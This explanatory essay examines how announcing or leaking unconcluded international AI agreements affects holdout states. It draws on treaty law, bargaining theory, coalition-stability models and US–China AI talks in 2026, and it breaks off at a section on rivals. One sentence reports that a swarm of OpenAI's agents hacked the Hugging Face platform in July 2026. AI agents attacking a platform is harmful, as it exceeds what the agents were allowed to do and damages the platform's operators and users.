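# Effects of publicising unconcluded international AI agreements on holdouts

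## Unconcluded agreements, publicity and holdouts

Governments often publicise an international agreement before the states it would bind have accepted it. They announce a proposal, publish a draft or set a date for signing, and sometimes an official leaks a text that the negotiators meant to keep private. This publicity is often meant partly to persuade states that have not joined. It may persuade them, have no effect, or make them refuse more firmly. For agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), there are only a few years of evidence.

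In September 2026, the United States publicised a proposal to China on AI incidents before any agreement was announced. After talks in New York on 20 September with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). On AI, *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two teams had also held dialogues on AI-related issues. It mentioned no proposal or agreement. Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported.

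In between, as far as the public could tell, the notification system was an unconcluded agreement, meaning an arrangement that has been proposed, drafted or announced but that the states it would bind have not yet accepted. China was the holdout, meaning a state that has not joined but whose participation others seek or need. The term implies no blame and covers allies and bystanders as well as rivals. Bessent's remarks were early publicity, meaning any official announcement, published draft or leak that makes an agreement known before states conclude it.

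### From proposal to accession

How much a holdout can still change an agreement depends on how far negotiations have got. A proposal may have few details. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) noted that Bessent did not elaborate on how the notification system would work. Once there is a draft, negotiators can amend its wording until adoption, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines as the formal act that establishes the form and content of a proposed treaty text. The states taking part generally adopt a text by consent, but an international conference can adopt one by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If 90 states vote under the two-thirds rule, it takes 31 to block a text, so a lone objector cannot. Negotiators then authenticate the text, usually by signing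 or initialling it, after which no state can alter its provisions unilaterally.

Adopting a treaty does not by itself bind any state. A state must consent to be bound, which it can do by definitive signature, ratification, acceptance, approval or accession, according to the glossary of DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that signs is mostly declaring an intention, which it confirms later by ratifying, often after a vote in its legislature. Some governments sign and never ratify. The treaty becomes law between its parties only when it enters into force, commonly after a set number of states have ratified it.

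Accession allows a state that did not sign a treaty to join after others have negotiated and signed it, with the same legal effect as ratification. It is possible only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties later agree to it, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of select depositary terms*, which is based on the UN guide. A treaty may be open to every state or only a limited number.

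Before a treaty is adopted, a reluctant state can trade its participation for changes in the text. Afterwards, it can do little more than accept or reject the treaty as written. A government that publicises a mere proposal therefore faces a holdout with a lot of room to bargain, and ideas for AI treaties leave more room than most. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above some threshold of training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The proposals' lowest thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference. Researchers and campaigners wrote these proposals, so no government has had to respond to them as it would to another government's draft, but they suggest how much would be open to negotiation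 if a government did propose a treaty.

A framework convention sets out broad aims and a procedure, and deliberately leaves the harder task of agreeing on specific duties to later protocols. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits substances that damage the ozone layer, developed from a 1985 convention in this way. A state can be a party to the framework and a holdout from the protocol, and early publicity for a protocol reaches states that are already part of the negotiations.

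### Treaties and non-binding texts

Many of the international AI initiatives that Scholefield and colleagues list rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has been trying to define how such agreements differ legally from treaties. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, set out a provisional definition of a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states, international organisations or a mixture of the two that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law. Treaties are also written agreements between states or international organisations, but they are binding. The committee avoided the word "parties", and preferred "adoption" to "conclusion" because conclusion is a term of treaty law. In the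 looser sense that matters for holdouts, states conclude a non-binding text when they endorse it.

A document's legal status depends on the intention of the states involved, not on its title. Governments often use the word "declaration" to show that they intend no legal duties, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. The states' intention can be hard to establish, according to the United Nations guide.

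Non-binding agreements can still have consequences. Fife noted that such an agreement can serve as evidence of how states interpret an existing treaty, and it can have binding effects under a participant's domestic law. The committee also foresaw cases in which one participant regards a document as non-binding and another does not. A cautious government therefore has reasons to stay out of even a non-binding agreement.

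A declaration needs no ratification, so a government can join easily and stop following it almost as easily. Signing one is therefore weaker evidence of a changed policy than ratifying a treaty would be. A holdout's refusal may be more informative than its signature, because the government has turned down a commitment that would have placed few legal obligations on it.

### Who makes an agreement public

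Governments have the most control over publicity when they make an official announcement, because they choose the timing and wording and need not wait for the other side. After the presidents' earlier meeting in Beijing, in May 2026, a White House fact sheet listed agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The two sides described even the concluded incident channel differently. The White House called it a channel for "super intelligence" incidents in a fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) referred only to "AI". A one-sided announcement is good evidence of what a government wants people to believe it has agreed, but much weaker evidence that the other government has agreed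 to it. The other government's silence is not a refusal either.

Publishing a draft is usually the decision of whoever holds the pen: a chair, a secretariat or a sponsoring state. It exposes particular clauses, and so gives holdouts and their domestic critics something definite to attack or amend. Sometimes that is the point. Fife's committee issued five draft provisions while reserving the right to revisit at least one of them in the light of states' comments. (Those provisions are guidance for governments and will not become an agreement, but treaty negotiators use the same method.)

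A public signing deadline set by the host or sponsors makes waiting visible, because a state that has done nothing by then appears to have declined. A scheduled summit can have some of the same effect. When Bessent spoke, the presidents were due to meet on 24 September and the press expected them to take up the proposal, as National Herald's *US, China hold trade and AI talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* reported.

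Leaks are different because the government may not have chosen them. The source can be one official, a faction that dislikes the deal, or another delegation, and outsiders often cannot tell which. According to Asia Times, Reuters first reported the planned US–China AI dialogue on 21 July 2026. A report of that kind can come from an unauthorised source or from a briefing that somebody senior approved. An authorised briefing reflects a government's strategy, whereas a hostile leaker may hope the publicity will wreck the talks.

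### Holdouts and their responses

A hesitant ally shares the sponsors' general aim but is held back by the terms, the cost or domestic politics. Publicity has the most obvious influence on this kind of holdout, because the ally has a relationship to protect. A participant that declines to sign took part in the negotiation or summit, so its government already knew the text, but publicity may have changed the political consequences of refusing. Bystanders took no part, so an announcement may be the first they hear of the agreement. Some bystanders will matter far more than others. The campaign group PauseAI, in its proposal for an AI treaty, gives priority to bringing in the United States and China, and then the European Union.

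Another kind of outsider is a rival that the members are targeting, such as a country that a group of chip suppliers wants to keep from catching up. The sponsors may not want it to join, but its response still matters. Not every rival is a target, since in September 2026 China was both the United States' main competitor in AI and the only possible partner for the proposed channel.

A holdout can respond to publicity by joining the agreement, either at once or later by accession. It can also bargain to weaken the text, which for an AI treaty might mean a higher compute threshold or a vaguer duty to report. It can wait, perhaps because it hopes to free ride (benefit from others' restraint without accepting any itself), or because it doubts that the agreement offers a club benefit, a gain that only members receive. It can harden its position, becoming less flexible than it was before the publicity.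 Or it can build a rival group with its own rules.

Some of these responses are easier to observe than others. Accession leaves a dated document, but bargaining happens mostly in private and shows up, if at all, as differences between successive drafts. A state that is waiting looks the same as one that is indifferent. States also combine responses, as when a government presses for a weaker text while recruiting partners for an alternative.

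### Why cause is hard to establish

The effect of publicity on a holdout is the difference between what it did after the agreement became public and what it would have done had the talks stayed quiet. Only the first can be observed, so researchers usually compare publicised negotiations with quiet ones. But governments choose which negotiations to publicise. They go public when they expect success and want the credit, and also when private talks have stalled and they want to apply pressure. Either practice can produce a strong correlation between publicity and holdouts' behaviour even if publicity has no effect.

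The choice of which negotiations to publicise can greatly distort comparisons between public and quiet talks, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that of 100 negotiations, 60 are close to agreement and 40 have stalled. The close ones succeed 80 per cent of the time and the stalled ones 20 per cent, whether or not they are publicised. If governments announce 50 of the close talks and 10 of the stalled ones, 42 of the 60 publicised negotiations succeed (70 per cent), compared with 14 of the 40 quiet ones (35 per cent). Publicity then appears to double the chance of success. If governments announce the other 40 instead, the percentages are reversed and publicity appears to halve it.

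The record is also incomplete, because outsiders often never learn of quiet talks that fail. In the first version of the example, 26 quiet negotiations fail and 14 succeed. If all 26 failures stay hidden, an observer sees only the successes and concludes that secret diplomacy never fails.

For single cases, the best available check begins with the holdout's position before the publicity. A state that accepts a proposal has changed its position only if it would have rejected the same proposal earlier. Lim and Kok reported that Beijing's stated objection was to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up in AI. An alert system does not restrict that ability, and Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, reported that the talks did not cover export controls on advanced chips. China may therefore have been willing to accept an alert system before the publicity. Similarly, a refusal after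 an announcement shows that a holdout's position has hardened only if there is evidence that it was more flexible beforehand.

Timing can rule out an explanation but seldom proves one. The AI partnerships that China formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 cannot have been an attempt to build a rival group in response to news of the US–China dialogue, because Reuters broke that news four days later. The September dates do not help to rule out an explanation. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported that China's commerce ministry counted the AI consensus among the results of talks that ran from 20 to 23 September, and Bessent spoke on the first of those days.

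The last step is to look for anything else that could have moved the holdout at about the same time. In the September case, the summit was already scheduled, the two governments were also negotiating tariffs at the same meetings, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, after which calls for common safety standards grew more urgent. Publicity is a credible cause when the holdout's earlier position is on record, the move follows the announcement, and other explanations fit poorly. The strongest support comes from the holdout's internal papers, in which officials give their reasons for changing course. Those papers are still secret for the 2026 AI talks, but the archives are open for many older negotiations.

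## How going public changes a negotiation

Bargaining theorists have described several ways publicity could bring a holdout into an agreement, and several ways it could make a holdout refuse more firmly. They deduce how leaders will act from assumptions about what leaders want and what they stand to lose. Their models are useful for deciding what to look for in the historical record, but they cannot show how often leaders really face those losses. Many of the models were developed to study military crises, where failed talks may end in war. When talks on an AI agreement fail, usually the only result is that a state stays out, so a holdout risks less by refusing.

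### Making retreat expensive

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000, which the seller would accept rather than lose the sale. The buyer can insist on $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, since the buyer would still gain by paying $18,000. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, he must take the $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more.

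Governments can commit themselves to a negotiating position by staking their reputations on it. Schelling observed that national representatives often seem to prepare for talks by making public statements that turn opinion at home against any concession. If their own public will accuse them of appeasement for every small retreat, and the other side can see this, their opening position becomes hard to distinguish from a final one. The tactic works only if the public knows both the original demand and the final terms, because otherwise people cannot tell that the leader has retreated.

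Schelling thought that a principle makes a firmer commitment than a number. A government that has told its citizens it wants an AI treaty to apply above 10²⁵ operations of training compute could probably accept twice that figure without much trouble at home. If it has promised never to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, it has no similar compromise available, because admitting any inspectors would break the promise.

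An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers for backing down from a public statement. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) includes audience costs in a formal model of an international crisis. Two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down becomes more damaging as the public confrontation goes on. This damage is in addition to the loss from conceding the issue itself, which is the same whenever the leader concedes.

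*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reviews the theory and explains that audience costs affect a crisis in two ways. They provide information, because a leader who is not serious will avoid statements that would be damaging to abandon. They also change incentives, because a leader who would have given way before speaking may prefer to stand firm afterwards. If one side can no longer retreat, the other gives in, but if both reach that point before learning how determined the other is, they may fight. Fearon expected democracies to have the advantage because their leaders answer to voters, although an autocrat may face similar pressure if powerful people at home could punish a retreat.

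By this logic, a holdout from an AI agreement will accept the announced terms if it prefers them to no agreement and has been waiting for better ones, because the sponsor's public commitment persuades it that better terms are not coming. A holdout that would rather have no agreement has no reason to accept, and the commitment makes it harder for the sponsor to improve the offer.

### When both sides commit

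*Pre-negotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2005) models leaders who can make public demands before talks begin. In an example with simpler assumptions than the paper's, two governments, A and B, are dividing 100 units of benefit, and each gets 40 if the talks fail. In private they could agree on any split that gives A between 40 and 60, since both would do at least as well as they would without a deal.

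Suppose A alone tells its public that it will take no less than 60, and that backing down would cost it 25. If A then accepted 55, it would be left with 30, which is less than the 40 it gets from failure. Even an offer of 59 would leave it with only 34. A will therefore refuse anything below 60, and B knows this. B gets 40 whether it agrees or not, so it has nothing to gain by holding out, and it gives way. (A careful government would demand 59 and leave B a small reason to agree.)

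Now suppose that B has also publicly committed to at least 55 and would lose the same 25 by backing down. The two demands add up to 115. If A gets its 60, B is left with 40 minus 25, or 15. If B gets its 55, A is left with 45 minus 25, or 20. If both retreat to an even split, each keeps only 25. Every possible deal leaves at least one government with less than 40, so the talks fail and the governments lose the 20 units they would have shared in a private deal.

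| Who commits publicly | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (assuming an even split) | 50 | 50 |
| A only, to 60 | 60 | 40 |
| B only, to 55 | 45 | 55 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

If B has already made its demand public, A does better to stay quiet and take 45 than to make its own demand and end with 40. Each government therefore wants to commit first, and deadlock is most likely when neither can see the other's commitment in time. Schelling illustrated this danger with two people bargaining by letter, each of whom may sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives. Two governments run much the same risk when they brief their own newspapers just before a summit.

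If the penalty for backing down is only 5 for each side, both can retreat to an even split and keep 45. That is better than failure, but each would have had 50 if neither had made a public demand. Leventoğlu and Tarar found that when the two leaders face fairly similar penalties, each does better by making a public demand whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both make demands that no agreement can satisfy and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. They saw this as a reason for negotiating in secret. Schelling had noticed that a government without a public of its own has a different motive for secrecy, which is to deny the other side the advantage it gets from having one.

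In this model, a holdout moves towards the sponsor's terms if the sponsor alone has publicly committed itself and those terms are at least as good for the holdout as staying out. If the holdout can also make a public commitment, it becomes less flexible. Whether the talks then collapse or just embarrass both leaders depends on how much backing down would damage them.

### Posturing

*Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (Stasavage 2004) starts from a different problem, that citizens cannot be sure their negotiators share their aims. A negotiator may want a quick deal for personal credit, or may care more about one industry than about the country. Citizens who can watch the talks judge a negotiator partly by the positions he or she takes, and taking a tough position makes the negotiator look loyal.

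Negotiating in public gives even a loyal negotiator a reason to bargain badly. Suppose she has learned in the talks that the other side's moderate offer is the best her country will get, but her public does not know this. If she accepts, she looks as if she has sold out, so she may reject an offer that would have served her country well. Stasavage called this posturing, and it makes a breakdown more likely. She has less to gain from posturing behind closed doors, because nobody at home can see it.

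Leaders who abandon a stated demand face a public backlash, known as an audience cost, but negotiators can also suffer for seeming soft when they have demanded nothing, so they may posture without having made any earlier promise. Even if a sponsor avoids provoking a holdout into announcing a fixed position, the holdout's negotiators might still refuse to compromise simply because their public has started to watch.

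In return, openness gives citizens some control. A negotiator who would like to trade away citizens' interests has to act more like a loyal one in public, and citizens have more evidence for deciding whom to trust. This control is most valuable to people with good reason to doubt their representatives. For example, citizens who suspect that their government is too close to its AI companies might reasonably accept a higher risk of failed talks to see what their negotiators say.

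Secrecy can also harm the agreement itself. According to a Tufts University summary of a talk by Troitskiy on secrecy in diplomacy between the United States, Russia and Ukraine, early private contacts can widen the range of possible deals and build trust. But if the secrecy lasts too long, domestic audiences may feel blindsided and ratification can falter. Too much secrecy also invites strategic leaks, true or false. A holdout's leaders could therefore win good terms in private and then fail to get them through their legislature.

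Stasavage's argument implies that a holdout's negotiators will harden their position when their public is watching, doubts their loyalty and sees the talks as a contest with a foreign power. But if citizens want their country to join an AI safety agreement, negotiators can prove their loyalty by being eager to sign, so publicity should make the holdout more willing to join.

### Letting a government yield in private

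*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) models a crisis in which both the government making a threat and the government receiving it have domestic audiences. A leader who gives in to a public threat suffers for it at home. If the threat is private, the leader may be able to give in without the public finding out why. A private threat is less credible, because the government making it can drop it without embarrassment, but it is also easier to obey. Kurizaki showed that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

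Using the earlier numbers, suppose A demands 55, leaving B with 45, and B's leader would lose 10 by yielding to a demand that everybody knows about. If A makes the demand in public and cannot retreat, B gets 35 by yielding and 40 by refusing, so it refuses. If A makes the same demand in private, B gets the full 45 by yielding. If it refuses, it gets 40 if A was serious and 50 if A was bluffing and settles for an even split. When B thinks the two are equally likely, refusing is also worth 45 on average. B will therefore yield in private whenever it thinks A is more likely than not to be serious, but in public it would refuse even if it were certain that A was serious.

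Kurizaki uses the dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada as a historical example. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that the United States would impose its own line if a joint tribunal deadlocked. The tribunal's British member then sided with its three American members against the two Canadians. The ruling infuriated many Canadians, but Britain could present it as a legal judgment rather than surrender to a threat. It is less clear whether Roosevelt's warning decided the vote.

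Private messages can carry some weight even between adversaries. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites Sartori's argument that states need to maintain a bargaining reputation, which makes their threats more credible. A government that will soon negotiate with the same officials over tariffs or chips has a reason not to bluff them about AI.

Publicity can also protect a weak holdout. Schelling pointed out that some threats would not survive being made public, so a government may be unable to make them in an open negotiation. A powerful sponsor might privately threaten to cut unrelated aid unless a small state signed, but hesitate to do so publicly. The small state would then find it easier to refuse in an open negotiation than in a private one.

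Kurizaki's model predicts that publicity will harden a holdout's position if its government would have accepted privately, but only by a small margin, and its public would see joining as submission. If joining is popular at home, or if the government can present the agreement as its own idea, publicity makes accepting little or no harder.

### Refusing and being seen to give in

Publicity can raise the cost of refusing and the cost of being seen to give in at the same time. Let *g* be what a holdout would gain by joining in private, compared with staying out. It is negative if the holdout prefers to stay out. Let *r* be the extra cost that publicity attaches to refusing, such as blame from allies, other governments or its own citizens. Let *s* be the extra cost of being seen to give in. Once the agreement is public, the holdout joins if

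*g* + *r* − *s* > 0.

In the example from Kurizaki's argument, B gains 5 by accepting A's demand but loses 10 by being seen to accept it, so it refuses. If refusing also brought B blame worth 6, accepting would leave it better off than refusing by 1 (5 + 6 − 10), and it would accept. Publicity can quite easily change the decision of a holdout that is close to indifferent, but it has to be very one-sided to change the decision of one that has strong reasons to join or to stay out.

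These quantities depend on what the sponsor makes public. If it publicises a demand, it makes it harder for itself to back down and tells the holdout not to expect better terms. If it publicises a promise, such as access to computing for members, it makes the promise harder to break. This could reassure a holdout that doubts it will ever receive the benefit, and so raise *g*. Publicising an offer that looks fair to outsiders also raises *r*, because they can see what the holdout is turning down. But the announcement identifies the agreement as the sponsor's project, which can raise *s*, particularly between rivals. Psychologists have also found that people tend to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, an effect called reactive devaluation.

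Bessent's remarks in September 2026 publicised his own government's offer. Because he gave few details, Washington had little to retreat from and China faced no specific demand that it could be seen to obey. On these models, the remarks should have put little pressure on either government.

Publicising the holdout's position is riskier. If a sponsor reveals that a state has refused, it may bring blame on that state, but the state's leaders would then have to reverse themselves publicly to join. An announcement that doesn't mention the refusal can have the same effect, because reporters will ask the holdout's ministers whether they intend to sign, and a hurried answer may be hard to take back.

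Revealing that a holdout has made a concession in private can expose its government to domestic criticism before it has anything to show for the concession. The government's easiest defence is to deny the concession and withdraw it, so someone who wanted the talks to fail would have good reason to leak it.

Schelling suggested that a negotiator can reverse some of the damage by helping an opponent show that a concession is consistent with what it said before. The negotiator must not claim too great a victory, or the opponent will not make the concession. Vague or variable wording helps. For example, the two governments' different descriptions of the September 2026 incident channel allowed each to present it to its own public in its own terms. A sponsor that publicises an agreement to win credit at home will find it difficult to limit its claims in this way.

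### Do leaders really pay for backing down?

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They argue that leaders avoid binding themselves so they can stay flexible while they find out what the other side will do. They cited an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in which a threat committed a previously uncommitted leader. Leaders more often warned of unspecified "grave consequences".

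Leaders who make a clear threat still have many ways out of it. They can argue that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned against, that a concession on another issue has made action unnecessary, or that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after it learned that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. Governments negotiating AI agreements would have many similar ways out. A government that had promised a binding limit on training could accept a duty to report large training runs and call it the first stage of a limit.

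Snyder and Borghard also argued that publics care more about the substance of a policy than about a leader's consistency. In 1898, for example, the British public and several ministers were already demanding firmness in a confrontation with France at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, when the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's hard-line correspondence. Observers thought that publishing it had made it hard for him to back down, but the publication is better explained as a response to hawkish opinion than as the cause of his government's firmness. Snyder and Borghard added that authoritarian governments tend not to see a democracy's threats in the way the theory requires. A holdout's leaders will be moved by an audience cost only if they notice the sponsor's domestic politics and believe that voters would punish a retreat.

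Schultz replied that audience costs may be strong precisely when nobody sees them, because leaders who expect heavy punishment for an empty threat avoid making one. Historians would then find few leaders who were punished. Snyder and Borghard answered that the theory requires leaders to run some risk of punishment, and that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, so researchers can observe what happens to them. Survey experiments give the theory more support, since respondents disapprove of hypothetical leaders who back down.

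In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to overcome the problem of unseen costs by estimating audience costs from a model of how states behave in disputes. They found that countries with higher costs were more willing to start disputes, an effect that conventional regressions had not shown. Once a dispute had begun, those costs encouraged the country to stand firm and its opponent to back down. The estimates are only as reliable as the model, and they concern confrontations between states, not invitations to join an agreement. Still, they are evidence that audience costs can matter even when few leaders visibly incur them.

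Another reply is that the costs need not be large. *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, analysed a model in which audience costs can make war less likely by giving a leader bargaining leverage, even when they reveal nothing about that leader's resolve. In the earlier example, A gains leverage even if backing down from 60 costs it only 10. A will not hold out for 60, but it will refuse anything below 50, because accepting 50 would leave it with 40 after the cost, the same as if the talks failed. Without the public statement, it would have accepted 40. B still has a reason to bargain after the announcement, but it can no longer get the best terms that were available in private.

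*Bargaining in public*, a University of Texas dissertation, argues that leaders adjust their exposure to political punishment by controlling how public their threats are. If so, a background briefing would commit a government less than a televised speech, and a holdout would have reason to treat the two differently.

Snyder and Borghard's objection weakens the case that publicity works as pressure more than the case that it hardens holdouts. If leaders can easily back down from their own public demands, a sponsor gains little by making them. But Snyder and Borghard also found plenty of evidence that publics care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat. A holdout's leaders could therefore suffer for giving in to a foreign demand even if they had never publicly refused it, and the sponsor's ability to back down would not protect them.

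## When a forming coalition attracts or repels outsiders

One refusal ends talks between two governments, but in a larger group some states can go ahead without the others. A holdout then has to compare what it would get inside the agreement and outside it. Economists who study environmental treaties have worked out how that comparison changes with the number of members. They assume that no higher authority can make a state join or stay, which is also true of agreements on AI.

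### Internal and external stability

A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), economists first used these two conditions in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties nobody can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource. Grabisch and colleagues noted that in early models of this kind, only two or three countries usually join. With the cost and benefit functions that economists most often assume, at most four join, however many countries there are.

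Suppose ten equal states are deciding whether to restrain their AI development. A state that restrains itself gives up 3.5 and brings every state, including itself, a benefit of 1, perhaps because accidents become less likely. No state will restrain itself alone, since it would give up 3.5 to gain 1. The members of a pact decide together and count the benefits to one another. Once a pact has four members, each member's restraint brings the group 4, which is more than the 3.5 that member gives up.

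In a pact of four, each member gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, each remaining member's restraint is worth only 3 to the group, so the other three give it up and the state that left gets nothing. The pact is therefore internally stable. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* calls the same mechanism a carrot and a stick: members do more when a state joins and less when one leaves, although doing less also hurts them.

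An outsider gets the full 4 without restraining itself. If it joined, five states would be restraining themselves and it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. News of the pact therefore gives the other six states a reason to free ride. The ten states get 26 in total, compared with 65 if they all took part.

Making restraint more valuable does not help. If each state's restraint were worth 2 to everyone instead of 1, two states would be enough to make a pact worthwhile. A pact of three would fall apart, because any member could leave knowing that the other two would carry on, and would get 4 instead of 2.5. The stable pact would shrink from four members to two, even though full cooperation would now be worth 16.5 to each state instead of 6.5. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, concluded that cooperation is often hardest when the potential gains are largest, because deterring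 free riders then takes penalties too severe to be credible. Similarly, in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), stable coalitions shrink as temperatures rise, and the threat of a climate tipping point encourages more free riding. A sponsor that publicises an AI pact with warnings of catastrophe may therefore persuade outsiders that restraint is valuable without giving them any reason to practise it.

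### Adding a benefit for members only

Now suppose that members share computing power, which is worth 0.6 to each of them for every fellow member. Suppose also that the treaty binds its members to restraint however few they are, so one state's choice no longer affects what the others do. If *m* other states are members, staying out is worth *m* and joining is worth

(*m* + 1) − 3.5 + 0.6*m*.

Joining is better when 0.6*m* is greater than 2.5, which means that at least five other states must be in.

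| Other members | Staying out | Joining, no club benefit | Joining, with club benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 6.5 | 11.9 |

The same calculation applies to a member considering leaving. Once six states are in, none of them wants to leave and each of the other four gains by joining, so membership should grow to ten. With four members, every state would rather be out. A treaty with five members could grow or shrink, since a sixth state would gain by joining, but each of the five would gain by leaving if it expected nobody else to join. The tipping point in this example is four, because above that number each remaining outsider gains by joining.

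Without the club benefit, a state loses 2.5 by joining, whatever the others do. Convincing it that nine others will take part only tells it how much it will get for free. With the club benefit, the same news is a reason to join. For climate policy, *Earth stewardship* describes this as a change from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination problem, in which each state wants to do its part as long as most others do theirs.

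### Expectations and visible refusals

When a sponsor announces an unconcluded agreement, no state has joined yet, and each government has to guess how many others will. Suppose the sponsor says that eight states intend to join, and a ninth government thinks each of them has a 60 per cent chance of doing so. It expects 4.8 of them to join, which makes joining worth 0.38 more than staying out. If it put the chance at 50 per cent, it would expect only four and would stay out. The announcement attracts outsiders only if they believe that the listed states are at least slightly more likely than not to join.

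If two of the eight then refuse in public, the ninth government expects 3.6 members instead of 4.8, and joining becomes worth 0.34 less than staying out. This happens even if it thinks the other six are as likely to join as before. It will probably think them less likely, since they have seen the same refusals and can make the same calculation. One or two public refusals can therefore undo an announcement that was attracting members, particularly when expected membership was only just high enough. A sponsor that lists states without their consent takes a considerable risk, because a denial is more noticeable than an absence from the list.

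Private assurances are a poor substitute for a public announcement. If the sponsor privately told each of the eight governments that the others were willing, each would wonder whether the others had received the same message and believed it. After a public announcement, every government knows what the others have heard. In laboratory versions of this problem, people cooperate more readily when they can communicate and watch what others do. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) expect countries' incentives to favour faster AI development until there are ways to coordinate that rest on common knowledge of the global risks.

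The order in which states join can also matter. Grabisch and colleagues modelled an agreement that countries enter or leave one at a time, in view of the others, and found that charging a country for leaving can produce a larger stable coalition. They suggested that the charge could also represent the value of a member whose presence encourages others to join. In the tipping example, the fifth state to join loses 0.1 if nobody follows but gains 1.5 if its signature brings in a sixth. A small payment, or the expectation that a sixth would follow, would therefore be enough to persuade it to join.

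### Penalties, thresholds and conditional treaties

Penalising outsiders can have the same effect as rewarding members. If each member withheld trade worth 0.6 from every outsider, the tipping point would be the same as with shared computing, because a state's choice depends only on how much better off it is inside than outside. But a trade penalty also hurts the members, so outsiders may doubt that members will impose it.

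The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, restricts trade with non-members. Barrett argued that this threat was credible mainly because members had their own reason to carry it out: they feared that production of the banned chemicals would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. The treaty also pays developing countries' compliance costs, which made it fairer to threaten them. Barrett doubted that climate negotiators could copy the arrangement, since almost every traded good involves some emissions and nobody could work out the right charge for each.

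*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies allow AI services into their markets only if the services meet verifiable safety standards. It describes export controls on chips as temporary, because more efficient algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous system needs. Some of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would limit trade with states that lack a safety certificate, or would share AI's benefits with states that join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty on superintelligence aims its chip export controls mainly at non-members.

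A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until a set number of states have ratified it. In the shared-computing example, a minimum of six makes ratifying safe, because no state is bound if fewer than six ratify, and each ratifier is better off in than out if six or more do. A government no longer has to guess what the others will do, so it can ratify without first believing the sponsor's announcement.

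Without a club benefit, the clause is much weaker. A minimum of six might produce six members, but a seventh state would still prefer to free ride. A minimum of ten works only if states believe that a single refusal would end the treaty, leaving everyone with nothing instead of 6.5. But if nine had ratified and the tenth refused, the nine would get 5.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. The tenth can foresee this, so it can refuse and collect 9. Publicity makes this worse, because leaders who have already celebrated the treaty at home will be reluctant to abandon it over one missing state.

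A conditional treaty binds its members only once certain named states have joined. For AI these would presumably include the United States and China, since a government that fears falling behind cares more about those two than about the total number of members. Cautious governments can sign such a treaty early at almost no risk, so their signatures are weak evidence that it will ever apply. The requirement also gives each named state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force.

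Exit clauses involve a similar trade-off. Governments are more willing to join an agreement they can leave, but an easy exit makes it harder for outsiders to believe that the members will stay, and a tipping point depends on that belief. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considered a cap on training compute signed by China and the members of NATO, and recommended letting any signatory withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. Finke accepted the drawback largely because a state that had not signed might acquire enough chips to catch up with the members. Without such a state, Finke would have recommended against a withdrawal clause.

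### A rival's decision to join

A rival has more to gain by staying out than an ordinary free rider does, because it may be able to overtake the states that slow down.

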